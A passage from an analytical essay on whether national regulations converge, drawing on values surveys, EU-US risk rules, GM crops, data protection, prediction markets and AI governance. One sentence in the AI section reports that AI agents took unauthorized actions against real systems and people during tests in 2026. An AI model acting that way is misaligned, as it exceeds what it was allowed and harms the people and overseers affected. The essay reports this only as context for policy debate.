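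A more basic problem with using these counts to test Hanson's claim is that they record organizations that states join. They omit most of the networks in which officials from different agencies meet directly, because many of those have no fixed membership or decision-making rules. Regulators could be forming one worldwide community, or several regional ones, with hardly any of it appearing in the data.

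### Values have moved apart

If people everywhere were coming to share one culture, their answers to the same questions should be growing more alike. The World Values Survey has asked representative samples such questions since 1981. By 2022 it had surveyed 76 countries at least twice and interviewed 406,185 people in them. It had asked 40 of its questions about values in all seven rounds.

The standard deviation between countries' average answers tended to rise for 27 of the 40 questions. The typical increase was small, about 0.004 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. But the standard deviation rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia, and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

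Australians and Pakistanis once gave similar answers about whether obedience is an important quality for a child to have. In the first survey of each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named it as important. In the latest, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did, so the gap grew from 7 percentage points to 31 and reversed direction.

Values can also diverge when countries move in the same direction at different speeds. Canada and Hong Kong both had average incomes of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 by 2020. Over those two decades, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Most of the worldwide divergence comes from rich Western countries moving away from everyone else on questions of personal freedom.

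Geographic closeness has also become more strongly associated with similar values. Analysts compared pairs of countries, taking wealth, religion and several other characteristics into account, and found that the standardized effect of closeness rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. An effect of 0.35 means that countries one standard deviation closer on the map were about a third of a standard deviation closer in their values. The increase is consistent with regional divergence, but the first figure comes from only 11 countries and the last from 52, so some of the change may reflect which countries took part.

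The divergence also seems to have slowed. Among 33 countries surveyed in each of three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s.

National laws diverge on some of the subjects the survey covers. Acceptance of euthanasia grew mostly in Western countries, and several of them legalized it. But the survey doesn't cover radiation limits or radio frequencies, and countries can agree on those even if their citizens disagree about divorce. Its results also can't explain why nearly every country still bans organ sales, since people who disagree about personal freedom might have different reasons for objecting to them.

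### Could elites converge while publics diverge?

Hanson's claim is about elites, so it could be true even if ordinary people's values are diverging. Comparing people by education is a rough way to test it. The psychologist Cindel White and her co-author Michael Muthukrishna compared nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries, using the same survey. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports that in 70% of these countries, highly educated people were significantly closer to Americans in their values than less educated people were. Russians with a degree, for example, were much closer to Americans than Russians with little education, who were very far from them.

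Higher education did not bring people closer to the values of China, Russia or India. This suggests that educated people lean towards the West rather than becoming more cosmopolitan in general. Muthukrishna attributes this to the Western origins of school systems. If he is right, regulators in different countries would share an outlook even if they had never met, and Hanson's remark that they attended the same elite universities would matter less.

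Other parts of the result fit Hanson's account less well. His elites are rich and prominent as well as educated, but income and social status did not have the same association with Western values. Those values also include less conformity to social norms, which would be odd in a community held together by fear of deviating. Hanson could answer that people who pride themselves on independence still conform to their own circle, which is plausible but hard to test with an opinion survey.

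White and Muthukrishna compared groups of people but did not track how those groups changed. Suppose that in 1990 a country's graduates stood 30 points from Americans on some scale of values and its less educated people stood 40 points away, and that by 2020 these distances had grown to 45 and 60. Graduates would be closer to Americans than their less educated compatriots in both years, even though they had moved further away. The study is therefore compatible with a worldwide elite that is converging, stable, or breaking up. Because the World Values Survey records education, researchers could find out which is happening by measuring the distance between graduates of different countries in each round.

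*Can education change the world?* (Van Hiel, Van Assche and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to expect the values of graduates to differ more between countries than those of the rest of the population. The study used surveys of 139,991 people in 96 countries to measure how strongly each person favoured freedom and self-expression over tradition and security. Education had a standardized association of 0.39 with these liberal values in the most developed countries, and 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the least developed.

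This seems to contradict White and Muthukrishna, but both results can hold at once. In this invented example, higher scores mean more liberal values.

| | Less educated people | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Developed country | 50 | 66 |
| Developing country | 30 | 37 |

If half the people in the developed country are graduates, its average is 58. In the developing country, graduates are 21 points from that average and less educated people are 28 points from it, so education has brought the graduates closer to the West. But the two countries' graduates are 29 points apart, while their less educated groups are only 20 apart. A graduate from the developing country may therefore feel more Western than her less educated neighbours and still disagree with Western graduates more than the less educated people in the two countries disagree with each other.

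Neither study looks at regulators separately. In many countries, graduates make up a large share of the population and include schoolteachers and engineers who never attend an international meeting. The few officials who do attend may be much more alike, especially if they studied abroad. As White says in York University's *Globally, higher education linked to ‘WEIRD’ cultural values, York-led study finds* (2026), "there's still a lot of diversity within highly educated groups". Researchers would have to survey regulators to show that they are an exception.

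Even a united elite might not get its way where publics disagree. Linos found that voters can give politicians a reason to copy other countries. By the same logic, voters can also give politicians a reason not to. A health minister in Pakistan might privately agree with her Australian counterpart about euthanasia and still have no chance of passing the same law.

### Is integration still growing?

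The KOF Globalisation Index, from a Swiss economic institute, combines measures of trade, movement of people and information, and political ties into one score for each country. The world average rose quickly from 1990 until the financial crisis of 2008, and has risen much more slowly since. If integration makes countries' rules more similar, that convergence should have slowed too, perhaps after a delay.

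The index mostly measures how much contact a country has with others, and much less which countries those are. Beckfield made the same criticism of studies that count how many organizations each state has joined. A country could raise its score by trading and signing treaties mainly with its neighbours, and would look more global while its region became more self-contained. A country's score also did not predict how unusual its values were, once wealth and other characteristics were taken into account, so contact with the world has evidently not been enough to make people's values alike.

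Some governments have reduced their ties. Britain left the European Union in 2020, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization. Beckfield's measure of density among states would barely change in either case, because both countries still share other organizations with nearly every state. Even if the United States left every organization, it would remove only 189 of the 17,955 pairs among 190 states, or about 1%. The measure weights the United States and Tonga equally, but losing the most powerful member matters far more for a theory about influence and prestige.

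An American withdrawal from an international organization would matter most if American officials stopped meeting their foreign counterparts. But withdrawing doesn't require a government to change its domestic rules, and American agencies can keep following international standards they helped write. Comparing American rules with other countries' before and after a withdrawal would help show whether membership had kept them similar.

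## Which rules still differ between regions?

Europe and the United States have quarrelled for decades over how to regulate food and chemicals. If a worldwide community of regulators exists, it should be easy to find there, because both are rich, they trade heavily with each other, and their officials attend many of the same meetings. Researchers disagree about whether the quarrels reflect a general split between the two.

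### Did Europe become more cautious than America?

In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a Regulatory Review article that shares its title with his book, the political scientist David Vogel argues that American rules on risks such as pesticides, car exhaust and new drugs were usually stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990. Since then, he writes, the European Union has more often been stricter, for example on beef hormones, chemicals and genetically modified (GM) food.

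Vogel thinks Europeans became more alarmed about risks than Americans did, and that American politicians divided along party lines over regulation while European conservatives often continued to support it. American agencies increasingly had to justify new rules with formal risk assessments, while the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which makes it easier for officials to restrict a technology whose dangers are still uncertain.

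Other researchers suspected that Vogel's pattern resulted from how he chose his cases. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested an earlier version of his idea on a random sample of risks. They gathered every list of risks they could find in English-language research, nearly 12,000 entries in all. Dropping entries about other regions and merging duplicates left 2,878 distinct risks, from which they drew 100. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if Europe's written rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers couldn't tell.

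| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 100 risks showed the full reversal that Vogel describes, from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. The average score moved towards Europe by 0.06 or 0.12, depending on whether the researchers gave less weight to scores they were unsure of. A full reversal changes one risk's score by 2 and the average of all 100 by 0.02, so three to six reversals would account for the whole shift.

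The two sides rarely disagree about individual cases. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) notes that its authors' earlier book and Vogel's both find Europe stricter since 1990 on beef hormones, GM food, chemicals and climate change. They differ on mad cow disease, where Wiener and colleagues find the United States stricter, especially about blood donations. Their general conclusions conflict because they chose their cases differently. Journalists and scholars write far more about transatlantic disputes than about rules that are the same in Europe and the United States. Someone who picked ten of the 21 cases that moved towards Europe could describe all ten correctly and still be wrong about the other 79.

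Vogel replied that he was interested only in important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues rechecked their sample and found that businesses caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, but that the number of full reversals among these was still five. They add that America became the stricter side on tobacco and fine particles in the air, which do far more harm than most of Vogel's examples. But their sample gives every risk the same weight, and a ban on hormone-treated beef matters more to trade and politics than most of the entries. So Vogel may be right about the disputes that occupied governments, even though he is wrong about regulation as a whole.

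The sample also offers a rough test of convergence, though neither side was mainly studying that. Nine risks went from unequal to equally strict rules, seven because Europe caught up and two because the United States did. Twenty went from equal to unequal, with Europe becoming stricter on nine and the United States on 11. By this count the regions grew apart, but neither became consistently stricter than the other. Some of the divergence may not be real, because the researchers had less information about the 1970s and scored a risk as equal when they couldn't tell which side was stricter. The scores also don't measure how much stricter one side was, and they cover written rules rather than enforcement.

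### How the split over GM crops spread

Breeders make genetically modified (GM) crops by inserting genes, often from another species, that add traits such as resistance to a weedkiller. The US Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that existing food law was enough to regulate them, and American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. European governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

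By then the EU had started approving GM crops again, under stricter rules. Food with GM ingredients must carry a label unless the GM content is accidental and makes up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient. Since 2015 member states have also been able to ban farmers from growing GM crops that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so.

European rules affect farmers elsewhere because traders store and ship grain in bulk. A 50,000-tonne shipment of maize reaches the 0.9% threshold if 450 tonnes of GM maize are accidentally mixed in. The rules are stricter for varieties the EU hasn't approved. In 2006, traces of an unapproved GM rice turned up in American supplies, and American rice exports to Europe collapsed. The company responsible later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

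Exporting countries therefore had a reason to reject crops that their own officials considered safe. For years Argentina, one of the largest growers of GM crops, generally approved new ones only after the EU had. Monsanto gave up on a GM wheat in 2004, when North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American food aid that contained GM maize. Its government said the maize might be unsafe, but it also worried that farmers would plant the grain and endanger exports to Europe. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted GM maize once it had been milled. Milling keeps people from planting the grain but doesn't make it safer to eat, so their governments were evidently more concerned about crops than about health.

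Trade also helped GM crops spread. The EU imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed, and China imports even more. Meat from animals fed GM soy needs no GM label in the EU. Brazilian farmers planted GM soy smuggled from Argentina before their government fully legalized it in 2005. Whether exporters chose to grow GM crops therefore depended on the crop and the customer, which is better explained by competition for markets than by fear of what foreign regulators would think.

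Gene editing is bringing the two sides closer. It can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. Argentina decided in 2015 that many edited plants wouldn't count as GM, and several other countries followed. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants did count. Britain's exit from the EU left England free to change the law, and it opened a simpler route for edited plants in November 2025.

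The following month, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed on a similar change. Plants whose edits could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding will be exempt from most GM rules, unless they were edited to survive weedkillers. The law will apply two years after it enters into force, so European farmers can't use the new route before 2028. Older GM crops stay under the existing rules. The United States has meanwhile moved the other way, at least formally. In December 2024 a federal court struck down the Agriculture Department's 2020 rule, which had exempted many edited plants.

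European officials may have learned from countries that approved edited plants earlier, but they also faced the problem that laboratories often can't tell whether a small change in a plant's DNA came from editing or natural mutation. Customs officers could test a shipment for GM rice, but they couldn't reliably enforce a ban on edited wheat from countries that don't track it.

### Data protection and the Brussels Effect

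Europe has had more success in spreading its rules on personal data. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. In her account, this requires the EU to have a large market, capable regulators and a preference for strict rules. The EU must also regulate something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it costly to run their business differently in each market.

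To illustrate the last condition, suppose a company has 100 million users, 25 million of them in the EU, and following EU rules costs it $1 per user a year.

cost of following EU rules everywhere = 100 million × $1 = $100 million

cost of following them only in the EU = 25 million × $1 + cost of running two systems

If running two systems costs more than $75 million a year, the company will save money by applying European rules to everyone. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Vogel describes the same behaviour in other fields, where multinational companies, including American ones, have adopted European product standards for everything they sell.

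Companies responded differently to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights, such as seeing and deleting one's data, to customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, so the regulation no longer covered them. A social network can apparently separate its users by region more cheaply than a car manufacturer can build two engines, so the Brussels Effect on companies is weaker for data than Bradford's theory might suggest.

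Governments have a separate reason to follow the EU. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries, but data can flow freely to a country if the European Commission judges its protection adequate. To win that status in 2019, Japan added rules that protect data from Europe more strictly than its own law required.

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar, counted 120 countries with data privacy laws in early 2017 and 172 in early 2025. About 70% of the 172 therefore had a law before the GDPR took effect, although many had borrowed from the EU's 1995 directive. The count doesn't measure how well countries enforce their laws.

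Market access can't explain every case, since some of these countries handle little European data. French-speaking data protection authorities founded their own association in 2007, and such contacts could spread a model among countries that share a language and a legal tradition. Still, the EU's market gives governments and companies a strong reason to follow EU rules even if nobody would blame them for refusing.

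The two other largest economies have kept important differences.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | GDPR, since 2018 | No general federal law; about 20 states have their own | Personal Information Protection Law, since 2021 |
| What a company needs before it uses someone's data | Consent or another legal ground | Usually nothing, but people can opt out of some uses | Consent or another legal ground |
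| Sending data abroad | Only with safeguards or to approved countries | Mostly free, with limits on bulk sensitive data going to China and other rivals | Large or sensitive transfers need a government security review |

China's data protection law closely resembles Europe's but restrains the state far less, so counting shared provisions would overstate how far the two have converged. The Chinese state can require companies to store data inside the country and hand it over. Chinese and German companies may ask customers for similar consent, but their customers have very different protection from the police.

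### A restriction that spread against Western wishes

Governments have also copied rules that Western elites dislike. Many countries now limit the foreign money that nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) can receive, or make those that receive it register under a hostile label. A 2012 Russian law required politically active groups with foreign funding to register as "foreign agents". Ethiopia had gone further in 2009, when it barred groups from working on human rights if more than 10% of their money came from abroad. It dropped that rule ten years later.

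In *Contentions over World Culture* (2020), the sociologists Patricia Bromley, Evan Schofer and Wesley Longhofer studied how legal restrictions on foreign funding for NGOs spread between 1994 and 2015. They interpret the restrictions as a reaction against the liberal model of society that Western governments and foundations had promoted through NGOs. This interpretation matters for world society theory, to which all three have contributed, because it means that states can copy each other in opposing the dominant model as well as in adopting it.

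The governments may simply have faced the same threat at home. Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash found in 2016 that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries had adopted such laws between 1993 and 2012. Countries that received more foreign aid were more likely to adopt them, especially after competitive elections. A government that has narrowly beaten its opponents has an obvious reason to cut off groups it thinks support them, whatever other governments are doing.

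But a government can both copy others and act in its own interest. In 2024, Georgia's parliament passed a law requiring groups with more than 20% foreign funding to register. Critics called it "the Russian law", while supporters pointed to a 1938 American law on foreign agents. The government went ahead despite huge protests and an EU warning that the law would damage Georgia's bid for membership. Hanson's theory could accommodate this if Georgian leaders had come to care about the opinion of a different group of elites, but it would then no longer describe one worldwide community.

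### Prediction markets six years later

Brad Enright, the British Gambling Commission's director of strategy, points out that betting exchanges, where customers bet against one another, have existed in Britain since 2000, and he compares today's prediction markets to them (Enright 2026, *Prediction markets*). Their customers were betting on elections long before 2020. Hanson overlooked Britain when he wrote in a 2020 Overcoming Bias post that regulations seemed to block public prediction markets on interesting topics almost everywhere.

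An article in the magazine Works in Progress disputes the claim for the United States as well. Federal rules barred contracts on subjects such as war, terrorism and gaming, which was taken to include elections. But companies could offer markets on many other subjects and mostly hadn't, which suggests that too few people wanted to trade. That explanation looks weaker now that monthly trading has grown from $5 billion to about $24 billion in the six months to April 2026 (Scott 2026, *The Global Divide Over Prediction Markets Regulation Amid Surging Volumes*).

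The growth has forced governments to decide whether an event contract, which pays a fixed sum if something happens, is an investment or a bet, and they have reached different conclusions.

| | Sport and politics | Finance and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal regulator allows many contracts; states are fighting sports contracts in court | Allowed |
| Britain | Allowed with a betting licence | Companies can't sell them to ordinary consumers |
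| Canada | Sport unavailable; politics still under discussion | A limited selection, lasting at least 30 days |
| European Union | Depends on national gambling law; several countries block the main sites | Companies can't sell them to ordinary consumers |

Britain and Canada allow nearly opposite kinds of contracts on future events. According to the law firm Katten, Britain's financial regulator permanently bans the sale of binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, to ordinary consumers. The ban covers contracts on financial events and some on the weather, while contracts on sport and politics fall under gambling law. Canadians can use one approved service to trade contracts on finance, the economy and the environment, but not on sport. Neither government seems to have copied the other or a common model, and each fitted the new product into its existing laws.

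The EU's financial regulator, ESMA, takes a similar position to Britain's. In July 2026, ESMA (2026) reminded companies that event contracts which count as financial instruments fall under national bans on selling binary options to consumers. Other event contracts may count as bets. According to *Europe Has No Licensed Prediction Markets. ESMA Just Raised the Entry Bar* (Chepkova, 2026), no prediction market had a licence in Europe at that point.

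Gambling regulators in Europe do act together. Nine of them, including those of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, coordinated a crackdown on prediction markets (Evans, 2026, *Nine European regulators coordinate crackdown against prediction markets*). Their joint statement warned of addiction and of fraud by people with inside information (quoted in Focus Gaming News, *European gambling regulators issue joint warning over prediction market risks*). Denmark added Polymarket to its list of blocked sites in August (Dawson, 2026, *Danish gambling regulator adds Polymarket to iGaming blacklist*). Czechia blocked Polymarket and then told internet providers to block Kalshi by 15 October (Tupikova, 2026, *Czechia Adds Kalshi to Its Gambling Blocklist, 11 Weeks After Polymarket*).

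The European authorities that blocked the unlicensed American site look more like a regional community of regulators than a worldwide one. But each had reason to block it without pressure from the others, because they all license betting companies that pay taxes and must follow rules on addiction, and an unlicensed site threatens that system.

American authorities disagree even among themselves. On 4 December 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, approved a final rule on event contracts (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026).

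Many states regard Kalshi's sports contracts as illegal gambling. Grigera Naón (2026) notes in *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June* that a federal appeals court sided with the company in April. By November, three appeals courts had split two to one on the question. In *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, the law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) reports that the CFTC sued Utah in late October to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and that Utah prosecutors charged the company and its founders with felonies a day later. He expects the Supreme Court to take up the issue.

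Gibraltar, a British territory with a large online gambling industry, has tried to profit from a technology that others restrict, as Hanson expected rival governments to do. The Government of Gibraltar's *Prediction Market Regulations 2026* (2026), in force since July, create a separate authorization for prediction markets instead of treating them as betting. According to *Gibraltar Enacts Prediction Market Fees and Duties Regulations 2026*, an operator pays £30,000 to apply, £100,000 a year, and a duty of 0.15% of its commission, so a company that earned £50 million in commission would owe only £75,000 in duty.

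Gibraltar's officials must consider its reputation when deciding whether to authorize an operator, and they can prohibit contracts that put that reputation at risk. Their authorization is not recognized in Copenhagen or Prague, where regulators can block a site run from Gibraltar as easily as one run from New York.

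## Are rules for artificial intelligence converging?

Governments are still writing their first rules for artificial intelligence (AI), so researchers can track whether the rules converge as they develop, instead of reconstructing the process decades later. The outcome also matters to a debate about whether the world could restrain AI if it wanted to.

### Could ordinary regulation hold AI back?

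AI Impacts' 2023 essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that a long halt to AI research would not require a global police state. Some people think it would, because researchers would otherwise move to whichever country allowed the work. The essay cites past cases of restraint. American regulators made new nuclear plants uneconomical, and countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. Regulation also nearly eliminated vaccine challenge trials. Other examples are human cloning, biological weapons and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, during which the rest of the economy kept growing.

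This argument needs only limited convergence, because restraint has to hold just in the countries that could take the lead. AI Impacts says that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that it usually doesn't move abroad when regulation crushes it there. Stopping people from inventing a technology is also much easier than stopping others from copying it. For AI, the countries that could lead are mainly the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers in these two countries build most of the most capable models.

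The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look. China has built many reactors and Britain ran a COVID-19 challenge trial, so the restraint on nuclear power and challenge trials wasn't worldwide. AI Impacts was also looking for cases of restraint, and it acknowledges that most technologies face no ban and that effective bans take a concerted effort. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them, so even a shared rule doesn't guarantee restraint.

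A common objection is that AI is cheaper to pursue than nuclear power and worth more to a rival. AI Impacts concedes that people can do AI research remotely, that they can copy a finished system as software, and that powerful AI might bring a large economic advantage. An invented example shows why the last point matters. Suppose one technology would add 0.2 percentage points a year to a country's growth, and another would add 2. After 20 years, a country that gave them up would be poorer by roughly:

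1 − 1 ÷ 1.002²⁰ ≈ 4% for the first technology

1 − 1 ÷ 1.02²⁰ ≈ 33% for the second technology

Fear of blame might stop a government from deviating to gain 4%, but it would have to be far stronger to outweigh a gain of a third of national income.

AI Impacts replies that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, and that training a leading model takes a lot of expensive hardware, which is easy to track. These facts would help governments enforce a limit, but don't give them a reason to want one. AI Impacts also doubts that politicians will believe forecasts of AI's economic value, since every new technology attracts hype. That argument was more persuasive in 2023. By September 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, was describing AI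 as a source of American growth and stock market gains.

### What the main rules require

Two comparisons, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), show how differently the large economies have approached AI.

| | What the rules cover | What is binding | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Banned uses, high-risk systems and general-purpose models | The AI Act, though the high-risk duties don't apply yet | European Commission for general-purpose models; mostly national authorities for the rest |
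| United States | No general federal law; California covers the most capable models | California's SB 53, since January 2026, and older laws on particular industries | California's attorney general; federal agencies in their own fields |
| China | Generative AI services, labels on AI-generated content, human-like chatbots | A separate set of rules for each | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies |
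| South Korea | "High-impact" systems in critical sectors, and generative AI | The AI Basic Act, since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan | Promotion of AI; guidelines for business | A 2025 law without penalties | No agency can fine a company under it |
| Britain | Government testing of the most capable models | No general AI law, only existing laws | Existing regulators; the AI Security Institute tests models but can't block them |

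*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that governments agree on the principle that stricter duties should apply to AI that could do more harm. But no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. So far AI regulators share mostly this principle, whereas nuclear regulators share many of their numerical standards as well as a principle.

The EU and California both use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide which rules apply, but, as with pollution limits, they set different thresholds. The EU's extra duties start at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California's law starts at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's extra duties but not California's. The two laws also define the dangers differently. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found no direct counterpart in the EU's law for "catastrophic risk" and "critical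 safety incidents", the terms that trigger California's duties.

Researchers disagree about whether the Brussels Effect will make European AI rules global. Some argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. Others reply that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market would cost too much. Both may be right about different duties, since a company can confine a risk report to Europe more easily than a change in how it trains its model.

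### Similar words, different force

National AI strategies spread fast. Canada published the first in 2017, 68 countries had one by the end of 2022, and 95 did by the end of 2025. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded the contents of 74 strategies, counting updated versions separately. The last column below is calculated from their counts and treats two strategies as matching if both include an element or both omit it.

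| Element | Strategies that include it | Pairs of strategies that match |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 of 74 | 92% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 of 74 | 85% |
| National security as a goal | 15 of 74 | 67% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 of 74 | 57% |

The strategies are nearly as divided on human rights as they could be, since the lowest possible figure in the last column is about 49%. Fewer than 30 strategies focus on legislation and regulation. Competition is enough to explain the agreement on research, because every government wants a share of a growing industry. Agreement on ethics looks more like emulation, since a government can endorse ethical AI while giving up almost nothing. Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies that weren't in English, which may have favoured governments that write partly for foreign readers.

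They also compared national strategies with regional ones and found the closest match in Africa. This would fit a regional community in which members follow the African Union. However, the Union adopted its strategy in 2024, after several members had published their own, so it may have followed them.

Schwab and colleagues studied rules instead of strategies in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. They recorded which provisions each had by July 2026 on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions are adopting similar kinds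 of provisions but differ in the legal force they give them.

Governments may be doing this for practical reasons and not only to look respectable. The 20 jurisdictions have to deal with models that foreign companies build, and most can't do much to a company they neither license nor tax. They have instead given most duties to the banks, platforms and other businesses that use AI, which regulators already supervise. About four in five of the bodies now responsible for general-purpose AI have mandates that predate it.

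Neither study tests why governments wrote similar provisions. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compares the public lists that governments keep of the AI systems they use. It treats the appearance of similar registers close together in time and place as only a hint of diffusion.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration in Paris calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain thought the text lacked "practical clarity" and neglected national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

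Alarm about AI grew in 2026. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real systems and people during tests. In September, the leaders of 20 countries and of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing of models before release, and asked the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards.

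The way they recruited one another resembles Hanson's account of elites. Norway's prime minister told the Journal that he texted Canada's, who answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Prominent people had also built support through the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched a year earlier. Its more than 300 supporters include 11 former heads of state and ministers. But these leaders were campaigning openly for new rules, whereas Hanson's regulators keep to existing ones for fear of standing out. The July disclosures could also have alarmed each leader separately. And neither the United States, the country that mattered most, nor China signed. That month President Trump brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

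The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies, and said others could still join. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk. The American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

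The drop from 58 countries to nine suggests that governments agree more readily on vague texts than on specific ones. The comparison is rough because the first declaration came from a large summit and the second from a meeting of about 50 people. Britain refused the first and signed the second, while China did the opposite, so the two groups of signatories aren't a settled community with a few outsiders.

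The Paris Call also relies on an international network of government institutes that measure and test advanced AI. The network includes the United States but not China. It is the closest thing in AI to a network of regulators, though most of its members aren't regulators. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. The institutes could still agree on how to test models before most governments require testing by law. If legislators later adopt those tests, AI rules will have developed much as radiation limits did.

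At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a broader framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

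These are three of Hanson's own fields, but governments can keep out foreign aircraft and drugs far more easily than an AI model that anyone can download. Governments have more power over companies that sell access to their models, and some of those companies want common rules. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive asked the Security Council in September for common standards. He may have been worried about the risks, but one set of tests would also cost his company less than many different ones.

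### Is the loosening imitation?

Several governments have relaxed or delayed AI rules. In January 2025, Trump ordered a new plan to remove barriers to AI development. Colorado postponed its law on high-risk systems in August 2025, and in November the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's duties for such systems. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026 without fines. The EU adopted its delay in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Most of the EU duties were due to start in August 2026, and the delay moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

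The timing of the delays suggests imitation, but there are other explanations. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. European companies also worried about falling behind American ones, and American officials were pressing the EU to regulate technology less. Governments can hardly have been learning from results, whether they delayed rules or adopted strict ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February that it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws in the EU, South Korea and California would affect risk. The delays are evidence against the idea that rules only get stricter, at least when governments think strict rules could drive an industry away.

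Events over the next few years should help distinguish these explanations. If missing standards caused the EU's delay, the duties will start on the new dates once the standards are ready. A further postponement after the standards are ready would suggest competition or American pressure. Imitation would be easier to see in a country that has few AI companies and doesn't depend on European standards. If such a country postponed its own rules soon after the EU did, and for about as long, it would have little reason other than the EU's example. If only countries with large AI industries loosened their rules, competition would be a better explanation.

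A serious accident would test whether fear of blame influences regulators. Suppose one government suspended an AI model, and within days others did the same, although nothing had gone wrong in their countries and no one had published the cause. That would resemble the later groundings of the 737 MAX. If the governments then lifted their suspensions at widely different times, they would probably have been more afraid of looking laxer than their peers than of looking different.

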